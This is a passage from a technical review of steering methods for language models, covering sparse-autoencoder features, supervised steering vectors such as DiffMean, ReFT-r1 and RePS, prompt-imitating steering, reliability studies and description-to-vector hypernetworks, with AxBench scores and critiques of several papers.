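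Paulo and Belrose found that many of the features an SAE learns depend on its random starting weights. They trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

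The share of features found in only one SAE falls slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the others. The rarest features were the least likely to recur. Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside longer words. Whether an SAE offered a feature for steering toward such citations would therefore have depended on its random starting weights.

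SAEs agreed more across runs when they were trained with the ‖z‖₁ penalty or for longer, and less when their dictionaries were larger. When a feature appears in only one SAE, the other may still represent the same information across several features, but a user who wants one labelled vector has much the same problem. DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used a single random seed for all of Gemma Scope, so comparing the released SAEs can't show how much another seed would change their features. AxBench takes its concepts from these SAEs, so its list presumably depends on that seed too.

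Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer one explanation for both the unstable dictionaries and the weak steering. They argue that many concepts lie on curved surfaces inside the model, as weekdays lie on a circle. Colours, for instance, form a bowl-like shape. An SAE can cover such a surface with many small patches, each a separate feature. Many arrangements of patches work equally well, so different runs give different features. Steering along the direction of one patch moves the activation off the surface, into a region the model seldom uses. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the average positions for two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. On this account, the model represents the concept in a form that allows steering, but a single feature is the wrong tool for it.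 The account best fits graded concepts like dates and temperatures, and may not apply to the many AxBench concepts that are close to single words.

### Choosing features by what they do

If the trouble is that many features have no useful effect, a researcher can measure the effect first and discard the failures. Arad and colleagues do this with an output score. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify one feature with a steering factor of 10. Among the feature's 20 listed tokens, they take the one that now ranks highest as the next word, and compute

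P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. On a neutral opening the second quantity is close to zero, so one run of the model is enough.

In practice the score is almost the same as p. At most 100 tokens can have a probability of 1% or more, so any such token ranks in the top 100 of a vocabulary of about 256,000, which makes the factor in brackets nearly 1. An output score of 0.01 means amplifying the feature gives one of its own tokens roughly a 1% chance of coming next. About 60% of the sampled features scored below this low threshold.

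In a first test, the researchers counted how often a feature's listed tokens appeared in 20-token continuations. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised the average count from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of this gain is expected, because the selection and the test use the same list of tokens. AxBench is a more independent check, because its judge looks for the concept in the feature's label. The table gives the overall scores that Arad and colleagues report for Gemma-2-9B.

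| Lowest output score kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. They are comparing their results with Wu and colleagues' SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140 at these layers. But even the unfiltered features in the table score well above those figures, so much of the difference comes from how the two teams ran the test. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. They also averaged each rating over the answers before taking the harmonic mean, which can raise the result but never lower it. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the strictest filter improved scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer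 31. Filtering therefore helped, but these gains don't show that SAEs are competitive with supervised methods, because a different team scored those methods under different rules.

Wang and colleagues select features with another measure, Δ Token Confidence, which doesn't use a token list. They take the k most probable next tokens and compute

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

once normally and once with the feature amplified. Features with the largest change in either direction count as promising. In their tests, selection by output score raised the average steering scores for the three models to between 0.233 and 0.292, and selection by token confidence raised them to between 0.289 and 0.399. They report an average gain of 52.5% over the output score, although the averages for the three models imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. Part of the advantage may also come from the procedure. Wang and colleagues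 divide the ranked features into tiers, measure how well each tier steers, and keep the best one for each SAE.

They also tested whether SAEs with more accurate labels steer better. Across their 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between the average label score and the average steering score was 0.298. This means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the better labels also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was clearest in the SAEs with the fewest active features per token, and it vanished or slightly reversed in those with the most.

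After selection, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.07, indistinguishable from zero, between label scores and the percentage by which selection improved each SAE. They concluded that interpretability is irrelevant for the features that steer best. The result supports only the narrower claim that good labels don't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, and an SAE that steered well from the start has less room for a large percentage gain. An accurate label may still be useful to someone choosing a vector.

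### Selecting features and labels together

The highest SAE scores come from Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment with Stack Exchange tags. Their matching procedure treats every feature as a detector for every tag. For each post, it computes the share of tokens on which the feature is active and predicts the tag if that share exceeds a threshold. It then evaluates the predictions with a calibrated F1 score.

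Ordinary F1 combines precision (how many of the predicted posts have the tag) and recall (how many of the tagged posts the feature finds). It depends on how common the tag is, which makes scores for different tags hard to compare. The calibrated version calculates what F1 would be if every tag occurred in the same fraction π₀ of posts:

F1 = 2·TPR / (2·TPR + ((1 − π₀)/π₀)·FPR + FNR)

TPR is the share of tagged posts that the feature finds, FNR the share it misses, and FPR the share of other posts that it wrongly flags. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, which gives FPR a weight of 999. A feature that finds half of the baseball posts scores 0.40 if it wrongly flags one in a thousand other posts, and 0.09 if it wrongly flags one in a hundred. The best matches are therefore features that are active on little besides the topic.

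The procedure discards tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then keeps the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum. Jørgensen and Hansen applied it to 11 forums, from cooking to law, using dictionaries of 131,000 features at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. They tuned the settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums provide a fairer test. When the steering strength was tuned for each pair, features from several forums scored about as high as AxBench's figure for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but below prompting.

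Their checks narrow down the cause of the gain. When they steered with 100 random features under their usual Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to those of Wu and colleagues, so more careful tuning of the strength can't explain the gain. The features that the procedure had selected still steered better than random ones after getting their Neuronpedia labels back, so part of the gain comes from the choice of features alone. Dropping the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. That is surprising after the failure of SAE-A, since the matching then relies on detection alone.

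The likely reason is that SAE-A has to choose a feature for all 500 concepts, even when the best available detector is a poor steering vector, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep a pair only if its match is among the 50 best in its forum. Their rule excludes most tags and nearly all features. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball, and almost nowhere else, may well be a better steering vector than one that is active on a single telltale word. But the two experiments also differ in their texts, concepts and layers, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

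### What selection costs in coverage

The 50 pairs from one forum use at most one in 2,600 of the dictionary's features. All 11 forums together give at most 550 pairs per layer, or 0.4% of the dictionary. This shows that the dictionary contains hundreds of directions that steer well toward a nameable topic. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work for a user who brings their own topic, since that topic has to be a popular tag on one of the forums and also be among the best matches there. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the available SAEs.

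The filter of Arad and colleagues makes the same trade-off. It raises the average by removing the concepts whose features fail, not by finding better features for them. One way to include the removed concepts is to give each a score of 0. At layer 20, the strictest filter then beats using all the features only if at least 54% of them pass, because 0.54 × 0.546 is about 0.293, the unfiltered score. At layer 31, at least 82% would have to pass. Across all layers, only about 40% passed a threshold ten times lower. The share at layer 20 is probably smaller, because that layer is in the first half of the model's 42 layers, where most output scores are close to zero. Layer 31 is in the last third, where output scores are higher, but the share passing the stricter threshold would have to be about twice the overall figure.

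Scoring removed concepts as 0 is harsh, since a user who knows that a vector doesn't work can use prompting or train a new vector instead. Filtering leaves fewer concepts to choose from, but it makes an SAE more useful in that users know in advance which vectors to trust. It takes about six seconds of computation per feature.

A comparison of how well steering scales to thousands of requested concepts has to start from a fixed list of those concepts. The experimenter would then choose each concept's feature by its measured effect on the text and count every concept without a working feature as a failure. SAE-A follows this design, except that it chooses features by how well they detect the concept, and it scored 0.157. The later, higher scores all come from experiments that kept only the concepts whose features passed a selection.

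## Steering vectors trained one concept at a time

Supervised methods compute a steering vector w from labelled examples of a chosen concept. They use the labels in different ways, and their AxBench scores range from near zero to more than half the score of prompting.

### Four ways to compute a vector

Difference in means, or DiffMean, requires no training. Like Panickssery and colleagues, the researcher subtracts one average activation from another, but the averages cover the activation h of every token instead of only the answer letter's:

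w = mean of h over positive examples − mean of h over negative examples

Wu and colleagues then rescale w to length 1. They also tested two related methods that rely less on the labels. One takes the direction along which the activations of the positive examples vary most. The other pairs activations at random, ignoring their labels, and takes the main direction of the differences within pairs.

A linear probe is a classifier. It computes the probability that a token comes from a positive example as

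p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h·w))

Training adjusts w to minimise the average of −log p over tokens from positive examples and −log(1 − p) over tokens from negative ones. Each token takes the label of its example, so even "the" counts as positive in a positive answer. The researcher then steers with w in the same way as with a DiffMean vector.

Neither method takes into account what the model writes when someone adds the vector. The supervised steering vector, or SSV, does. It adds w to every token's activation while the model reads a positive answer y to an instruction x, and gradient descent changes w to make that answer more probable:

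minimise −Σ log P(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y; h ← h + w)

The model's weights stay fixed. This is the language-modelling loss, the same quantity that ordinary fine-tuning minimises.

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), trains one direction to detect the concept and to produce it. It first computes a detection score for each token i:

a_i = ReLU(h_i · w)

It then adds w to every token, with a strength equal to the average of the k highest detection scores in the text. The loss is

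−Σ log P(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y; steered h) + λ Σ a_i, where the second sum covers only tokens outside the top k

If a five-token text has detection scores of 0.1, 4, 0, 2 and 0.3, and k is 2, the top two scores average 3, so the method adds 3w to all five tokens. The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the other scores, or 0.4λ. It pushes weak detections toward zero, so that w responds to only a few tokens. After training, ReFT-r1 steers like DiffMean, adding the same vector at every token.

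### Scores on AxBench

The table gives the overall scores, out of 2, that Wu and colleagues report for each model and layer. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scores higher than the SAE feature, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
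| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| SSV | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

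LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights. LoReFT keeps the weights fixed and trains a low-rank edit of the activations at several layers, so the change depends on the activation it receives. Both learn only from the positive examples. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.676, but Wu and colleagues had the resources to run it for only 20 concepts on the smaller model. The two methods related to DiffMean scored 0.105 and 0.127.

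The prompting baseline is strong. GPT-4o-mini writes a separate prompt for each concept, optionally with examples, and is instructed to have the model mention the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question", which is close to what the judge rewards.

The gap between prompting and steering depends on the model. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, ReFT-r1 reaches 91% of prompting's score. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B it reaches only 37%, because prompting improves greatly in the larger model and ReFT-r1 doesn't. Vectors also work better at the earlier of the two layers in each model. DiffMean's score is 40% lower at the later layer in the 2B model and about half as high in the 9B model. Each layer has its own list of concepts, but the layer is a likelier cause of the drop than a harder list, because prompting doesn't involve a layer and scores about the same on both lists for a given model.

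The win rates show that the vectors work better for some concepts than for others. Because a tie counts as half a win, ReFT-r1's 81.8% means the SAE feature did at least as well on between 18% and 36% of concepts. The SAE features average only 0.165, so the trained vector probably failed on many of those concepts too. For DiffMean, the range is 41% to 83%.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

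DiffMean and the probe recognise a concept in existing text about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940, but DiffMean scores more than twice as high when they are used as steering vectors.

The difference in means and the best linear detector can point in different directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first rises with both legal language and formality, and the second rises only with formality. The positive and negative examples are equally formal on average, so the difference in means is (1, 0). The first coordinate alone is a mediocre detector of legal language, because it is also high for a formal letter with no legal content. Subtracting the second coordinate improves the detector by cancelling the formality. If both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each group, the best linear detector points along (1, −0.9), 42 degrees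 away from the difference in means. Steering along (1, −0.9) adds legal language but also removes formality, even though the legal examples were no less formal than the others.

If both groups of activations are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear detector points along Σ⁻¹ times the difference in means. DiffMean measures how activations change when the concept is present, while the probe is fitted to tell the groups apart and can use any coordinate that helps, including ones unrelated to the concept.

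The experiments in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fit this account. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the best steering direction was always closer to the difference in means. For sentiment, a direction between the best probe and the difference in means steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means itself. This advantage shrank or vanished when the texts for probing and steering matched.

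A detector may also point along directions that have little effect on later layers. To test this, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds the directions in which a change most affects later computation, for each concept and layer, then trains a probe restricted to them. These restricted probes steered much better than ordinary ones, particularly in early and middle layers, while their median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Most of the information that ordinary probes used from the other directions was therefore unnecessary even for detection.

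The angle between the best direction for detecting a concept and the best direction for controlling it depends on the concept. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the two nearly coincide for output format but are about 83 degrees apart for hallucination, which there means inventing answers about things that don't exist.

A difference-in-means vector does not always steer well either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies which of two conflicting instructions a model obeys, such as one asking for JSON and one for plain text. The difference in means separated the cases best, but adding it had little of the intended effect and caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, did control which instruction the model obeyed. A probe trained on all the conflicts together was weaker, because the conflicts with the largest shifts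 in activation dominated it.

Some goals may not have a usable direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven attempts to make a model answer correctly more often, including a probe, a difference in means and three trained adapters. None worked consistently on new questions. One adapter's reward rose during training, but the adapter did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 held-out tasks. These tests were small. Still, correctness is a less natural target for a fixed vector than a topic or a tone, because whether an answer is correct depends on the question.

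### Learning from preferences

SSV has the lowest score in AxBench's table even though its training, unlike that of DiffMean or the probe, targets the model's output. Its language-modelling loss isn't the cause, because Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained a single vector with the same loss and got between 0.568 and 0.788 in the same four settings. They tuned the training more thoroughly and added factor sampling, which multiplies the vector by a randomly chosen steering factor at each training step so that the vector works at a range of strengths.

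AxBench scales each vector by its largest recorded activation, which may also have hurt SSV, the only one of these vectors without a fixed length. Doubling SSV's length also doubles that activation, so the steering becomes four times as strong. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but excessive steering would produce a near-zero score like SSV's.

The main proposal of Wu, Yu and colleagues is reference-free preference steering, or RePS. For each concept it uses 72 instructions, each with two answers, an ordinary one y and one with the concept, y^c. A language-modelling loss only makes y^c more probable. RePS makes y^c more probable than y when the vector is present. It computes

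Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / |y^c|) log p_w(y^c | x) − (1 / |y|) log p_w(y | x)

where p_w is the steered model's probability and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The weight β⁺ comes from the unsteered model's probability p:

β⁺ = max(log p(y | x) − log p(y^c | x), 1)

If the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −40 and the concept answer −100, β⁺ is 60. Training therefore concentrates on answers the model would hardly ever write without steering, such as a coding answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

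A second quantity, Δ⁻, reverses the two answers. The ordinary answer should win when RePS removes the concept's direction from the activation:

h ← h − (ReLU(h·w) / ‖w‖²) w

Training minimises −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the sigmoid function that the probe also uses. The loss is small when the right answer scores well above the wrong one in both cases.

BiPO, an earlier preference method, keeps the steered model close to the original by comparing their probabilities. Its vectors average only 0.192 on AxBench. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that staying close to the original prevents the drastic changes many concepts require, so RePS drops that constraint.

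RePS vectors score 0.756 and 0.606 at the two layers tested in Gemma-2-2B, and 0.892 and 0.624 at the two tested in Gemma-2-9B. They average 0.720, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1. But the plain vector with factor sampling averages 0.650 without training on preferences, so it already achieves about three fifths of the improvement over ReFT-r1.

RePS's advantage over the plain loss nearly disappears in larger models. On 100 concepts, RePS scored 1.230 with Gemma-3-12B and 1.269 with Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.219 and 1.228 for the plain loss. (These models wrote answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128, so their scores aren't comparable with the Gemma 2 ones.) Prompting scored higher, at 1.486 and 1.547. Interventions with more parameters did worse than a single vector here. LoRA trained with RePS scored 0.982 on the 27B model and LoReFT scored 0.436, though Wu, Yu and colleagues say that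 a longer search for training settings might have helped both.

The same vectors can suppress a concept when the steering factor is negative. The concept rating for this test is 2 minus the usual rating. RePS and the plain loss did about equally well on the Gemma 2 models. On the larger Gemma 3 models, RePS did better, scoring 1.035 and 1.031 compared with 0.912 and 0.940 for the plain loss. Prompting scored higher than both in every case.

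RePS samples the steering factor during training, but the user still has to search for a good one afterwards. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) proposes training the factor together with the vector.

### Imitating a prompt

Since prompting usually scores highest, *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) examines how a prompt changes the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the model twice on the same answer, once with a steering prompt before the instruction and once without, and subtracted the activations token by token. The difference at each token is in effect the steering vector that the prompt applies there, and its size varies greatly. When they prompted a Llama model to be sycophantic, the change was large at punctuation between sentences and at points where the answer could go in different directions, and close to zero at many other tokens.

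Ordinary steering adds the same αw everywhere. Their prompt steering replacement, or PSR, instead computes a strength from each token's own activation:

h_i ← h_i + α · ReLU(h_i · v + b) · w

Here w is the steering vector, and v and b belong to a small detector that sets how strongly to apply it. If the detector outputs zero for a token, that token stays unchanged. ReFT-r1 trains one vector to determine both where to steer and in which direction, whereas PSR has a separate vector for each.

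Heyman and Vandeputte trained PSR with either the language-modelling loss or an imitation loss, which minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those that the prompt produces, summed over the steered layer and all later ones. They also built versions that intervene at every layer. To isolate the effect of PSR's varying strength, they trained constant vectors with the same losses. The table shows the AxBench scores for interventions at layer 20 of each model and, on the same concepts, at all layers at once.

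| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, language-modelling loss | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| PSR, language-modelling loss | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| Constant vector, imitation | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR, imitation | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant vectors at all layers, language-modelling loss | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| PSR at all layers, language-modelling loss | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| Constant vectors at all layers, imitation | 0.783 | 1.053 |
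| PSR at all layers, imitation | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The scores in the first row almost match those of ReFT-r1, which are 0.509 and 0.630 in these settings. The detection half of ReFT-r1 therefore seems to add little to its steering, although it also gives the user a detector.

When PSR intervenes at a single layer, neither varying the strength nor imitation helps consistently. On the small model, varying the strength helps but imitation hurts. On the large model, imitation raises the score by more than 0.2, and varying the strength makes no difference when combined with imitation. Even at constant strength, a RePS vector scores 0.892 in that single-layer setting. PSR beats prompting on both models only when it combines imitation with an intervention at every layer. It does better because its outputs express more of the concept, though they are somewhat less relevant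 on the small model.

A constant vector can steer a model even though it doesn't change the activations the way a prompt does. In the layer where Heyman and Vandeputte add the vector, the activations end up further from the prompted ones than they would be without steering. Later layers apparently redistribute the vector's effect, since the activations there move closer to the prompted ones and the steering strength begins to vary across tokens, as it does under a prompt.

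Imitation and PSR both helped on three personality traits, including sycophancy. With Llama-3.2-3B at a fixed level of coherence, DiffMean reached a trait score of 46.1 out of 100. A constant vector scored 72.5 when trained with the language-modelling loss and 79.3 when trained with imitation. PSR trained with imitation scored 91.1.

PSR was weaker on formatting instructions from the IFEval benchmark, such as writing everything in capitals. A single-layer PSR made Gemma-2-9B follow 66.1% of them, compared with 13.4% for a constant vector and 85.7% for a prompt. The researchers fixed the constant vector's strength at 1 to match another method's conditions, which put it at a disadvantage. For several kinds of instruction, imitation training barely reduced the error, which suggests that a single direction cannot reproduce what the prompt does. Some instructions also contain a number, such as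 how many sections to write, which one vector per type of instruction cannot represent.

### A supervised dictionary of 16,000 vectors

All of these methods scale by repeating the same procedure for each concept. Wu and colleagues computed DiffMean and ReFT-r1 vectors for the roughly 16,000 concepts of Concept16K and released them as supervised dictionaries, which researchers can use in place of an SAE of similar size. The 500 test concepts are a sample of the same SAE feature labels, so the average ReFT-r1 vector in the dictionary should score about 0.51 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, more than three times the score of the SAE features themselves.

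When Wu and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the ReFT-r1 vectors for Gemma-2-2B, the vectors grouped by genre (text, code and mathematics) and then by subject. One small cluster contains "error messages related to system calls and file operations", "terms related to programming errors and error handling" and three more like them. Separately trained vectors for similar concepts end up close together, which is reassuring, but the cluster also shows that the list contains near-duplicates, so 16,000 vectors cover fewer than 16,000 distinct concepts. Because the list comes from SAE labels, the supervised dictionary has the same gaps as the SAE. Unlike an SAE, however, it can be extended to a new concept without retraining the other vectors.

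Wu and colleagues also tested whether vectors trained on one model work in another. They trained ReFT-r1 on both Gemma models for the same concepts and fitted an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, from one model's vectors to the other's, leaving out the 500 test concepts. Vectors translated from the 2B model to the 9B model scored 0.541, against 0.630 for vectors trained there directly. In the other direction the scores were 0.444 and 0.509. Detection hardly changed. The two models therefore arrange thousands of concepts in similar ways, and translation preserves about 86% of the steering score. Wu and colleagues write that the translated vectors outperform fine-tuning, but LoRA scores higher in their own tables, with 0.602 and 0.641 in these settings. Fitting the map took thousands of vectors from both models, so it saves work only for concepts added later.

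### How reliable a single vector is

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined how consistently difference-in-means vectors work across requests in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set covering one behaviour. For each question, they measured the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the answer that shows the behaviour, minus the logit of the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results, whose slope is the question's steerability. A negative slope means that steering pushes the model away from the behaviour.

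Steerability varied widely between behaviours and between questions about the same behaviour. For several behaviours, nearly half of the questions had a negative slope. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A" and others when it was "B", even though the training examples used both letters equally often.

Tan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat and found that the same behaviours tended to be steerable in both. Vectors that worked under one system prompt or user prompt mostly worked under another, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually steer to get behaviour the model doesn't already show.

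In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by testing 36 of these behaviours on Llama-2-7b-Chat. Steering moved the logits the wrong way on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours, and 50% is no better than chance. Better prompts for collecting the activations didn't solve the problem. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86) but performed about equally well.

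Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. The first is how closely the differences in activation within each pair of examples agree in direction. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it represents them poorly if they point in very different directions. The second is how cleanly the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with high agreement and clean separation, and it had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions.

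Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes from these results that a single direction is too simple to approximate how the model represents many behaviours. But noisy examples would also make the differences scatter, and Tan and colleagues list small or poor datasets as one possible reason some behaviours are hard to steer. Whatever the cause, both measures need only the training activations, so researchers could use them to find weak vectors in a large dictionary before generating any text. The evidence so far comes from one model and from multiple-choice questions.

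*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a predictor with broader support. It measures how well a concept's representation at each layer aligns with the directions the model uses to choose its output. In each of five models, the predictor's highest value at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering toward them had no effect. This agrees with what Arad and colleagues found for SAE features.

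*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that most studies test every concept at the same layer and at one or a few fixed strengths, so a vector can score low because it is weak or because it needed a different layer or strength. Tan and colleagues, for instance, used layer 13 for every behaviour in Llama. AxBench tunes the strength for each concept but not the layer, so it may underrate vectors that would work better at another layer.

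Steering looks somewhat more effective in free text than in multiple choice, at least for broad properties. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered the summaries of 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with difference-in-means vectors, each computed from 100 pairs of texts. They could control topic, sentiment and readability in all 13 models. Toxicity barely changed until the steering strength exceeded about 2, when the text was already deteriorating. Safety training had probably taught the models to avoid toxic text. These results are averages over 250 articles, so some individual summaries may have moved the wrong way. The study also tested only four properties, far fewer than the thousands in a dictionary, and three of them are broad qualities of the kind that vectors handled best in SteerEval.

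## Generating a steering vector from a description

The generators that turn a description into a steering vector are hypernetworks, which are networks whose output serves as parameters for another network. Ordinary training searches for the parameters θ that suit one task. A hypernetwork H takes a representation of the task t and computes them directly:

θ_t = H(t)

For steering, t is the concept description, sometimes with the user's instruction, and θ_t is the steering vector. In Gemma-2-2B this vector has 2,304 numbers, while a square weight matrix of the same width would have 5.3 million.

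### Predicting vectors that already exist

Wu and colleagues tried a simple version in an appendix to AxBench. They had already trained a ReFT-r1 vector for each of about 16,000 concept descriptions. They added a linear layer to Gemma-2-2B and fine-tuned both to predict the vector from the description, leaving out the 500 test concepts.

For those unseen concepts, the predicted vectors were almost as good at detection as trained ones, with AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.965 in the two Gemma models compared with 0.965 and 0.966. They were weaker at steering, scoring 0.415 in the 2B model and 0.466 in the 9B model at layer 20, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for the trained vectors. One likely reason is that the steering factor multiplies a vector's errors along with the vector itself. The predicted vectors still beat DiffMean in both models, even though DiffMean had examples of each test concept.

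Wu and colleagues examined predicted vectors by listing the output tokens each one promotes most. A description about business and entrepreneurship gave "investment", "asset" and "financial". The title of the *Tao Te Ching*, written in Chinese, gave "ethical" and "moral", which suit the book's subject but are not specific to the book. The predictor worked better with English descriptions.

### How HyperSteer works

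Sun and colleagues train their hypernetwork, HyperSteer, on the text that the steered model should write, so they don't need existing vectors as targets. Their best version handles the description "write as a legal contract" and the instruction "explain how to bake bread" as follows:

1. The base model, which is the model to be steered, processes the instruction. HyperSteer keeps its activations at layer 20.
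2. The hypernetwork processes the description. It starts as a copy of the base model without the last few layers, and training then changes its weights. In each layer, the description's tokens exchange information with one another and then collect information from the stored activations. This second operation is called cross-attention.
3. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network of fully connected layers, converts the final vector of the description's last token into the steering vector Δ. The last token is the only one that can draw on the whole description, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.
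4. The base model answers the instruction with Δ added to every token's activation at layer 20.

Training minimises the same language-modelling loss as SSV, again with the base model's weights fixed. Gradients pass backward through the base model's upper layers to Δ, and then into the MLP and the hypernetwork. SSV trains each concept's vector separately, whereas HyperSteer adjusts the weights that produce every vector, so an example about contracts can also change the vector for wills.

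The training set is Concept16K without its negative examples, which leaves roughly 1.15 million answers. In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's answers with ones from Gemma-2-2B and got lower scores. They suggest that Gemma's answers may be worse, or that the judge may give higher scores to text from its own model.

The cross-attention design is a simplified form of *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system for locating information inside Llama-3-8B. HyperDAS takes a description such as "the country of a city" and two texts, such as "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It selects a token in each text and a set of directions that should encode the country. It then copies the values along those directions from "Paris" into the last token of "Vienna". If the selected tokens and directions are correct, Llama-3-8B continues "Vienna is in" with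 "France".

On RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an intervention changes the intended attribute and no others, HyperDAS scored 84.7 with a separate hypernetwork for each type of entity and 80.7 with one for all types. The previous best method scored 76.0. HyperSteer needs only one text, the instruction, and adds its vector to every token instead of choosing some.

### Three versions and their scores

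Sun and colleagues compare three versions of the hypernetwork with different inputs. The simplest gets only the description, and another gets the description followed by the instruction's text. The cross-attention version gets the description and the base model's activations on the instruction. The table gives their overall scores at layer 20, with prompting and ReFT-r1 for comparison. Held-out concepts were not in the training set. Held-in concepts were, but their test instructions were new.

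| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and instruction text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |

When given only a description, HyperSteer produces one fixed vector per concept, as ReFT-r1 does. On concepts seen in training, it matches ReFT-r1 in the 2B model and beats it in the 9B model, so a single network can replace thousands of separately trained vectors with no loss in performance. On unseen concepts in the 2B model, it scores 0.373, below the 0.415 that Wu and colleagues got by predicting existing vectors. In the 9B model it scores 0.633 against their 0.466, but HyperSteer uses a copy of the 9B model,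 whereas Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the 2B one. The two teams also used different lists of unseen concepts.

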